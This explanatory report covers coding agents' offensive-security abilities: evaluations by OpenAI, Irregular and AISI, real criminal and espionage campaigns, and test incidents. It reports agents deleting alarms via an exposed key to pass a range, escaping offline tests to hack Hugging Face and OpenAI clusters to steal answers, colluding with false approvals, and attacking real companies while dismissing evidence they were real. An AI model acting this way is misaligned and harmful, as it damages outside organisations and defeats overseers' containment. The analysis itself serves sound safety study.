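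Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, should give equally narrow access. A porting agent may need to read one repository and propose changes to it, but it doesn't need access to the customer database or the power to approve its own work. The team should also check any permissions the agent sets up for other programs. In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra still sometimes gave automated jobs broader permissions than they needed.

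A sandbox protects the computer the agent works on, but it doesn't make the code safe to run elsewhere. A malicious package may do nothing until the finished program runs on a server with real customer data.

### Checks before merging a converted program

A team about to merge could work in this order, starting with problems that might force it to redo part of the port:

1. List the old program's known vulnerabilities and decide which the new version must fix. Mark those differences as intentional in the parity tests.
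2. Write down who may see or change each kind of data. Test every way into the program as a stranger, as an ordinary user and as the wrong user.
3. Compare the new list of packages with the old one. Have a person confirm the name and publisher of each addition, and fix its version.
4. Search for temporary values, empty functions and `unsafe` blocks. Run Miri where possible, and review the boundaries with C libraries separately.
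5. Fuzz every part that reads outside input, including in the release build, since debug builds can hide faults.
6. Give a different model a security review with permission to criticise the old design. Ask it to demonstrate each flaw on a private test copy, and have a person review the permission checks.
7. Replace any credentials the agents could have read, then merge and begin a gradual rollout.

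## Testing whether a coding model can attack computer systems

Developers test a model's hacking ability by giving it targets they own, such as a website with a known flaw or a simulated company network. The model gets an objective, common security tools and a harness that lets it work for hours. A program then checks whether the model reached the objective. Testers often switch off the safeguards that make a released model refuse such work, to find out what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards.

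OpenAI compares the results with two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. According to OpenAI, it could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (those whose owners have closed the easy ways in), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

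OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the higher threshold, Critical. The first is being able to find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The second is being able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither definition contains a number, so people must judge how many systems count as "many" and how much hardening is reasonable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group and company leadership make that judgement after reviewing test results and other evidence. Their decision determines which safeguards a model needs.

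### Puzzles, web flaws and simulated networks

OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause large-scale damage or avoid detection. From late 2025, the company used one test for each skill.

Capture-the-flag puzzles, or CTFs, test how well a model can find exploits. To solve one, the model must use a flaw in a program, a website or an encryption scheme to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI uses public puzzles that require professional knowledge and at least two linked steps. It reports pass@12, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would therefore have a 72% chance of solving it by this measure.

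This is a reasonable way to measure the best a model can do, since an attacker with a private copy of some software can also keep trying. But the puzzles are designed to have solutions, and the model doesn't have to choose a target, stay hidden or plan what to do after breaking in.

CVE-Bench tests how consistently a model can exploit real vulnerabilities in open-source web applications. It is named after CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 tasks. The model gets neither the source code nor a description of the flaw, so it has to probe the running application from outside. The score is the average over three attempts, so a task the model solves one time in ten adds only a tenth of a point on average.

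GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102. The tasks involve web application flaws that OpenAI's experts consider relatively straightforward. Attackers also target other software, such as operating systems, where a flaw usually gives them much more access.

A cyber range tests a whole attack on a simulated network. The model must plan, break into one machine, use it to reach others and achieve a goal such as stealing a file. OpenAI's ranges were more realistic than CTFs, but they had little of the clutter that builds up on a network after years of use, so the right path was easier to spot. Most also had no defences that could interrupt the model if its activity was too conspicuous.

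In February 2026 OpenAI compared three coding models on 15 range scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine (60%), GPT-5.2-Codex eight (53%) and GPT-5.3-Codex 12 (80%). Each model had 16 attempts at a scenario and passed if any of them succeeded. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of a pass is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts at a scenario would pass it 56% of the time, and one that succeeds on half of its attempts would almost always pass. A pass doesn't distinguish between them, although the second model would be much more useful to an attacker. The rule can also give equally capable models different results. If two models each succeeded on 5% of attempts, one would pass and the other would fail about 49% of the time.

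Models sometimes pass a test in an unintended way. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex reached the flag but had set off so many alarms that the test range blocked it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left exposed, deleted the alarms and took the flag. In another scenario, it recovered a password from a poorly protected logging service instead of breaking the encryption it was supposed to study. OpenAI fixed both faults and retested the model, which then found the intended flaw in the encryption scenario but failed the one with the alarms.

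When an agent exploits a tester's mistake in a programming test, METR calls it cheating. This is harder to dismiss in a hacking test, because a real attacker would also use anything the owner had left exposed. Still, a pass that depends on such a mistake is weak evidence of the skill the scenario was meant to measure.

### Irregular's tests

OpenAI also has outside testers. Irregular, a company that specialises in the hacking abilities of AI models, keeps its challenges private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Its shorter challenges cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking simulated networks, and evasion, which means getting past monitoring and other defences. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds the latest scores to those that OpenAI published for the Codex models:

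| Average success rate | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vulnerabilities and exploits | 80% | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 79% | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion | 49% | 53% | 51% | 52% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the choice of challenges and the harness changed between tests. When Irregular retested GPT-5.2-Codex in February, its network attack score fell from 79% to 68%. But the evasion scores hardly changed between December 2025 and September 2026, while Astra reached 100% in the other two categories. This suggests that the models got much better at breaking into systems but not at avoiding detection.

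For GPT-5.2-Codex, Irregular also calculated the average cost per success by dividing the total cost of all runs, including failures, by the number of successful runs. This came to $5.90 for vulnerabilities and exploits, $17.90 for evasion and $32.80 for network attacks. Cost per success is more useful than a success rate for judging the threat from a patient attacker, who can pay for more attempts. It is less useful when a failed attempt alerts the target.

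Irregular's harder test, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to carry out a multi-stage attack, choose between paths and recover when its understanding of the network turns out to be wrong. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* described this weakness in late 2025. The best models of the time were good at individual actions, such as writing a correct command or reading a log, but poor at strategy. They lost track of the goal over thousands of steps, lost information about the network as the context window filled, and couldn't work out what to try next when an approach was blocked. An agent porting a large program has the same three problems.

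### Does coding skill carry over?

If migrations and attacks need the same skills, training a model for long coding tasks should also make it better at hacking. The most direct evidence is from December 2025, when GPT-5.2-Codex achieved the best capture-the-flag (CTF) score of any OpenAI model up to then. OpenAI attributed this partly to compaction, and gave the same explanation for the model's large gains over older models on CVE-Bench, where the model tries many commands and tools in what OpenAI describes as an almost brute-force search.

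OpenAI had developed compaction to help with long programming projects, so the gain looks like a coding improvement that carried over to cybersecurity tasks. But the report includes no run with compaction switched off, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had compaction, and GPT-5.2-Codex was only slightly better on CVE-Bench.

Compaction should help most on cyber ranges, where the model has to remember what it has found on several machines. Yet of the 11 scenarios that OpenAI used in December, GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight and its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, passed nine. Their results differed on three scenarios, two of which only the older model passed. Under the one-in-16 rule, a gap of one scenario is far too small to show that the newer model was worse, but the range results don't support OpenAI's explanation of the CTF score.

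GPT-5.2 Thinking is a better comparison because GPT-5.2-Codex is a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI optimised for coding agents, so the two models differ mainly in the extra training. Both passed the same seven of the 11 scenarios. GPT-5.2-Codex also passed an eighth, but only through an unintended weakness in the scenario, which OpenAI has since repaired.

The general model scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex in Irregular's repeat tests in February: 100% against 68% on network attacks, 80% against 75% on vulnerabilities and exploits, and 53% against 52% on evasion. Both ran in Irregular's own harness, which may have put the coding model at a disadvantage if it had adapted to OpenAI's. The Qwen team found that coding models trained in one harness didn't transfer strongly to others. Even so, specialising in coding brought no visible benefit here beyond the CTF score.

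This suggests that once a model can program well, as GPT-5.2 Thinking already could, more coding practice adds less to its hacking ability than general reasoning does. Coding skill presumably still matters, because a model that can't write code is unlikely to break into a server.

One of the scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass is stronger evidence for the role of long-horizon skill. The model had to control a machine over an unreliable connection, which all three earlier models had failed to do. OpenAI describes the attack itself as fairly simple, but carrying it out took a lot of guessing, checking and waiting to see which channels still worked. Since the attack required little specialist knowledge, the improvement probably came from persistence and recovery from failure, which a long migration also needs.

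Claude Mythos Preview is further evidence that hacking ability can emerge from general gains in AI, since Anthropic reportedly hadn't trained it on security tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also warned that this is happening, according to gentic.news. Irregular is more cautious about the causes. Models' success rate on its hardest short challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% that autumn, which it attributes to a combination of better reasoning, training data and harnesses.

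A developer could separate these causes by taking three copies of one model, giving one extra coding practice, another the same amount of security practice and the third neither, and then testing them all in the same harness. OpenAI's comparisons are between finished products, which differ in several ways at once. Even in a controlled experiment, the developer would have to decide whether fixing a memory bug counts as coding or security practice, and much of the practice that improves one skill would also help with the other.

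### Why GPT-5.3-Codex counted as High

OpenAI regards strong results on CTFs, CVE-Bench and the ranges as necessary for High, and calls the required scores canary thresholds. A model that misses one of them is probably not High, but reaching them all doesn't prove that it is, so OpenAI then has to look at the rest of the evidence.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach all of them. Its CTF score matched GPT-5.2-Codex's, and its CVE-Bench score was three points higher. If the threshold for consistency lay between the two CVE-Bench scores, about three additional successful attempts were enough to reach it. The improvement on the ranges was clearer. In one scenario, a server was running an altered program, and earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI supplied details that the exploit needed. GPT-5.3-Codex noticed the program, found a copy, worked out the flaw and took control of the server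 without that help.

Other evidence weighed against a High rating. The model failed one scenario because it couldn't avoid detection, failed another that involved attacking the network's infrastructure, and solved nothing in CyScenarioBench. The ranges it passed weren't the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's definition. Because the evidence was mixed, OpenAI applied the High safeguards only as a precaution.

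That was a sensible way to decide. If OpenAI was wrong to treat the model as High, some security researchers would face unnecessary checks. Wrongly treating it as below High might have given attackers a tool without safeguards for months before anyone noticed.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached Critical

OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, but in August 2026 it said that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September it concluded from positive evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold.

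*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that models were becoming too capable for the existing hacking benchmarks. OpenAI retired both its capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) and CVE-Bench because models were scoring close to the maximum, and adopted harder tests of exploit building.

The ExploitBench benchmark contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the agent receives a short description and the fix, and has to write a working exploit. It earns credit for up to 16 stages across five attempts, and gets full marks if any attempt makes V8 run code of the agent's choosing.

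Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspects that this score is too high because the model's training data included descriptions of some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given but got full marks by recalling and exploiting a different published vulnerability in the same engine.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39.0% on these. The drop from 100% is probably partly because Astra could not rely on memory, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far fewer tokens, and it found and used its two zero-days during this test. On ExploitGym, another test in which models build exploits from known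 vulnerabilities, Astra scored 42.4%.

Building an exploit from a known flaw does not meet the Critical definition, so OpenAI also had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both. It combined the browser vulnerabilities into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file, and the operating system vulnerabilities into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control. These are the most serious results in OpenAI's report, but the company describes the assessments as "expert-led", so it is not entirely clear how much the experts steered the model.

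Irregular tested Astra on real software and devices as well. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges with no planted flaw and no prepared route, so the model may have to discover a new vulnerability. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol 34:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and apparently inaccurate ones, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. But Astra did better than the other model at every level below Elite. Its discoveries included a zero-day in a widely used database system that let an attacker take over the server process, and another on an up-to-date phone that let an app change text messages it only had permission to read. Astra also exploited the JavaScript engine of a common browser,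 though Irregular had disabled the protection that would normally contain the damage.

Astra's average success rate was 59% on CyScenarioBench, which had been too hard for the Codex models, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Less than a year earlier, Irregular had described a weakness in long attacks, which had now largely disappeared, at least in simulations.

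OpenAI and Irregular differ somewhat on how well Astra can attack computer systems. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could endanger real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's Critical rating depends on success against hardened targets. Both findings could be correct, because the two organizations tested different targets and Irregular's phrase may describe a stricter standard. The definition of Critical also requires success against "many" systems, and a browser and an operating system are a short list. A rating of High would have been hard to defend after these results, but the case for Critical still depended on a generous reading of "hardened" and "many".

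### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI provided evidence on the other half of the definition, a new attack from start to finish. AISI started with CTFs but moved to ranges because of the puzzles' limitations, as one of its researchers explains in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Its early ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but the newest, Zero Energy, does not. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

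The range simulates a company that does secret commercial research. It has separate networks for offices, administrators and researchers, encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each computer for attacks. A model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a password for any of these systems. It has to gain administrative control of the research network without guidance.

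AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median successful run had these costs:

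| | Time | Model usage |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly a thousandth of what Bun's port cost in tokens.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts is much stronger evidence than one in 16. At 95% confidence, the true success rate on this range is at least 78%. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

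AISI says the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It says it had not seen any of these behaviours in its earlier ranges. Programming skill was part of the attack, because a model that could only run existing tools would have had to stop when they didn't work.

The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's would be, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the many reasons AISI gave. OpenAI's safeguards were off. A Windows protection for stored passwords was also off, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The company had no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

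AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the ones in front of them. The models skipped part of the attack AISI had meant to test. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

The absence of defenders matters more. The computers ran automatic protection, but nobody investigated the alerts, and no person or AI system tried to remove the intruder. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give a competent security team plenty of time to notice something. Irregular's evasion scores have improved little, so a range with active defenders might produce a very different result.

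AISI points out that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could also improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A criminal group with some experience could leave the technical work to the model and judge for itself when to stay quiet.

AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result is good evidence that the models can devise an attack when given only a general goal, but weaker evidence of how they would perform against hardened targets, because of the disabled protection and the misconfigured router.

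### Anthropic's models and open-weight models

AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, though it expects to test other companies' models. The comparable results for Anthropic's Mythos models come from AISI's earlier ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

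A later version of Mythos Preview raised the success rate on The Last Ones to six of ten attempts, according to the news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts in one report and three of ten in another. On AISI's expert-level CTFs, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

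Ten attempts each are too few to establish which company was ahead in the spring, but designing sufficiently difficult tests quickly became harder. In April, the best models failed most of their attempts on a weakly defended network. By November, a newer model succeeded every time on a network with no deliberately planted vulnerability.

If an open-weight model had the same abilities, anyone could run it without the developer's safeguards. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that both Chinese and American models already have meaningful offensive abilities, and many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Booz Allen, a consultancy with a stake in the subject, uses its findings to argue for more American spending on offence and defence.

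Booz Allen rightly warns about testing a model by itself, arguing that the danger depends on the whole system, including the harness, the tools and how much the model may do without approval. A developer can test a model in the best harness available at release, but once the weights are public, others can keep improving the harness for years.

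## Judging the danger to real systems

A test score measures ability, but a real organisation is harmed only if somebody attempts an attack and it succeeds against systems that no tester prepared. Since late 2025, evidence about this danger has come from flaws that agents found in software already in use, from criminals and spies who used coding agents, and from agents that broke into companies during tests without being told to.

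### Finding flaws with and without a guide

Andrew MacPherson's search for flaws in React needed a week of expert guidance after single prompts failed. The React team published three new vulnerabilities on 11 December 2025. OpenAI mentions one that could expose a program's source code, which would help an attacker but wouldn't by itself give anyone control of a server.

By 2026, a single prompt was sometimes enough for a model to find a serious security flaw in a large program. For its *AI security benchmark 2026*, the software consultancy EPAM used the same prompt to ask 15 models to review a real program of about 350,000 lines. The program sent a secret key to visitors' browsers, and its servers treated anyone who held the key as a trusted internal system. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the best report, scoring 94%. The much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini put the flaw at the top of its list in all three of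 its runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 also found it in all three runs, but always listed it below less important problems, where a busy reviewer might never reach it.

This task was easier than MacPherson's because the tester already knew about the flaw and the prompt told the agents to look at keys and at secrets exposed to the browser. GPT-5.2-Codex, which came out a week after the React disclosure, scored 78%, so much of the difference between the two cases probably comes from the target rather than from newer models.

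Better evidence comes from July 2026, when agents OpenAI was testing found previously unknown flaws in a commercial product OpenAI used and in the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person guided them, and nobody had asked them to look there. Experts had led the tests in which GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system, so the July discoveries are stronger evidence that an agent can now find such flaws without an expert like MacPherson. However, the agents had far more computing power than he had, and they shared what they found.

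### Spies and criminals

The best-known espionage case became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

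Claude scouted the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it copied. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude used an exploit, went deeper into a network or took data away. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In Anthropic's example of one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could supervise about 25 break-ins at once.

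Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may be shrinking, since an agent can test a password by trying to log in with it.

Anthropic notified the authorities and some of the organisations affected, but it doesn't name any outside body that checked its findings. Only Anthropic has the records of what the group asked Claude to do.

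Outsiders have examined a campaign against the Mexican government more closely. An unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million figure can't be a count of living individuals.

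Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to study those about a water utility in the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them attack programs that Claude had written. The longest was a 17,000-line script, which Claude kept revising as parts failed. The attacker set the tasks, and the GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

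While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to the systems that monitor and control the water supply. The attacker had shown no interest in such systems, but Claude identified the server as a valuable target and tried to guess its password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls. OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it had banned the attacker's accounts (reported in Claims Journal, 2026).

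Coding agents have also helped with ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. A gang called Aurora used Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet, against ten victims between 8 April and 26 May 2026, according to Gambit research reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. The gang supplied passwords or an existing way into the victim's network, and the agent then explored the network and tried to gain wider access. Most of its commands failed at first, and only some of those worked after revision.

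Reuters itself reviewed data from these attacks, and a second security company, CloudSEK, published its own report. The Reuters article in Claims Journal (2026) counts at least seven firms, including a Belgian chemical company.

Four more campaigns appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

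| Group | What agents did | What people did | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware when security products detected it, sorted stolen mail | Directed the intrusions and adjusted the agents' instructions | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang | Searched for leaked passwords and keys, explored networks, copied data | Set goals and demanded payment | About 200 customers of one software supplier and thousands of another's |
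| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Scouted networks and looked for unknown flaws around the clock | Carried out intrusions with an agent's help | About 50 organisations, at least three of which lost data or control of systems |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Scouted websites, reviewed code and helped to write an exploit for an undocumented flaw | Chose political targets and built the attack software | At least four websites through that flaw, and 140,000 records from a campaign platform |

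Anthropic is the only source for most of this, though Microsoft separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to how often misuse succeeds. Many other attempts may have failed, and attackers who used another company's model, or an open-weight one, wouldn't appear in Anthropic's records.

All these campaigns used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The damage so far has therefore come from models much less capable than those that set records in the latest tests.

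The attackers did not always pay for their AI use. The hacktivist ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen access keys, and some ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's own AI account after breaking in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on the Zero Energy range may already be cheap for a legitimate tester, and a criminal spending someone else's money may pay even less.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

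In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could build exploits, without the full safeguards it applies to released products. The agents were supposed to work offline and, in most cases, alone, but they got onto the internet, left one another messages and looked for the answers to the test. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and reached the database that held the solutions.

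OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the damage. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

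An unreleased research model did most of this. OpenAI's main explanation is that its agents were trying to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already got the expected answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from days of attacks on another company.

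Messages between the agents made things worse. One agent objected in its reasoning to harming a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during the research model's training, which had reinforced it. This may have contributed to the agents' behavior.

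Outsiders have checked this account more thoroughly than most of the misuse cases. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any task, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. That fits OpenAI's explanation, although six days isn't long to study so many agents.

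After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Irregular, which also tested OpenAI's models, had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | Harm | How the model treated its target |
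|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and user data from a company, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped on realising that it was real |
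| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems | Attacked after failing to abort the task |

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models had reason to think their targets were simulated. Anthropic changed its explanation in September, when *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* attributed them to the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real and to their recklessness in pursuing the task.

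Anthropic based the new explanation partly on experiments with Mythos 5. It restarted the model from points in the original run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw single results from the run, without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have had enough information to recognise that the system was real.

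Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Even at that low rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can expect a few break-ins unless it isolates the tests properly. The first search missed the incident with Opus 4.6. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. METR has agreed to investigate independently, but the explanation given here is Anthropic's own.

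Newer models behave better in simulations of these incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of Anthropic's simulated runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the newer Claude models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, or they might make the same mistake as Mythos 5.

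OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around a test. An ordinary customer's coding agent is therefore much less likely to do this than the test incidents might suggest. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, reported by AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately connected it to the internet. A test can therefore harm outsiders even when its internet connection is intentional.

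### From test scores to victims

CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, argues that AI is "lowering the barrier to entry" for attackers. In CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, he gives the example of a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited technical ability and no state backing. With help from AI, they compromised more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026.

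Anthropic's own cases only partly support its stronger claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The Russian espionage group was experienced, and one of the two Chinese students had interned at a security company. Better examples are the hacktivist and the attacker in Mexico, who showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and relied on Claude for it, although the attack on the water controls was the part that failed.

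On the other side, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos plays down what the test incidents reveal about attackers. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he treats the incidents as failures of containment and argues that the basic security practices of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Dragos also warns against hype, saying that the attackers it tracks show no sign of using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure and that the techniques used in Mexico were already well documented. Its restraint is more convincing because it sells protection for such infrastructure and would profit from more alarm.

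Anthropic's incidents support McKerchar. Claude got into the companies in the July report with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and better passwords would have stopped some of it. The Hugging Face break-in fits less well because the agents used flaws that nobody knew about, so quick patching couldn't have kept them out. Monitoring might have helped, since OpenAI calculates that the system it now uses would have raised an alarm more than a day before they got in.

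The tests provide little evidence about active defenders, and the real cases are mixed. Hugging Face shut the intruders out after two days and published a warning before it knew who they were. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, Anthropic had managed to reach two, and neither had noticed anything. For organisations like these two, a simulated network that nobody is watching is fairly realistic.

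Even attentive defenders may respond too slowly. One of the ShinyHunters attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, much faster than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15 hours on AISI's range. Against an attack that fast, a response that takes two days, as Hugging Face's did, would come long after the attacker had taken the data.

Simulations can also make agents look weaker than they are. Testers usually run one agent, or one team, on each attempt. The 1,200 agents in July worked on separate tasks, but an exploit that one found became available to the rest. A criminal could set up this kind of sharing deliberately, and adding up the results of individual runs wouldn't predict how well it would work.

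A stronger reason to doubt that exploit-building scores predict harm is that most attackers don't need new exploits. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, and the Chinese espionage group relied overwhelmingly on public tools. Anthropic thinks AI adds more danger by making every stage of an attack faster and broader than by producing exploits in bulk. If that is right, a cheap model that can explore a network and sort stolen files may be a bigger threat to most companies for now than one that can exploit a modern browser. GPT-6 Astra's score on browser exploits would be more relevant to the targets of intelligence agencies, whose systems have fewer easy ways in.

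Figures on harm are the hardest to interpret. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) counts 2,279 victims that ransomware gangs named publicly between April and June 2026, up 7% from the previous quarter and 43% from a year earlier. Aurora's ten known victims in that period equal less than half a percent of that total. The length of task that models can finish, by comparison, would rise by nearly 80% in a quarter at METR's latest rate of growth.

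Those growth rates measure different things, but they suggest that harm isn't rising as fast as ability. Attackers still have to find victims who will pay, and developers have restricted the strongest models. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is little reassured by this lag. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on Planned Obsolescence, she calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

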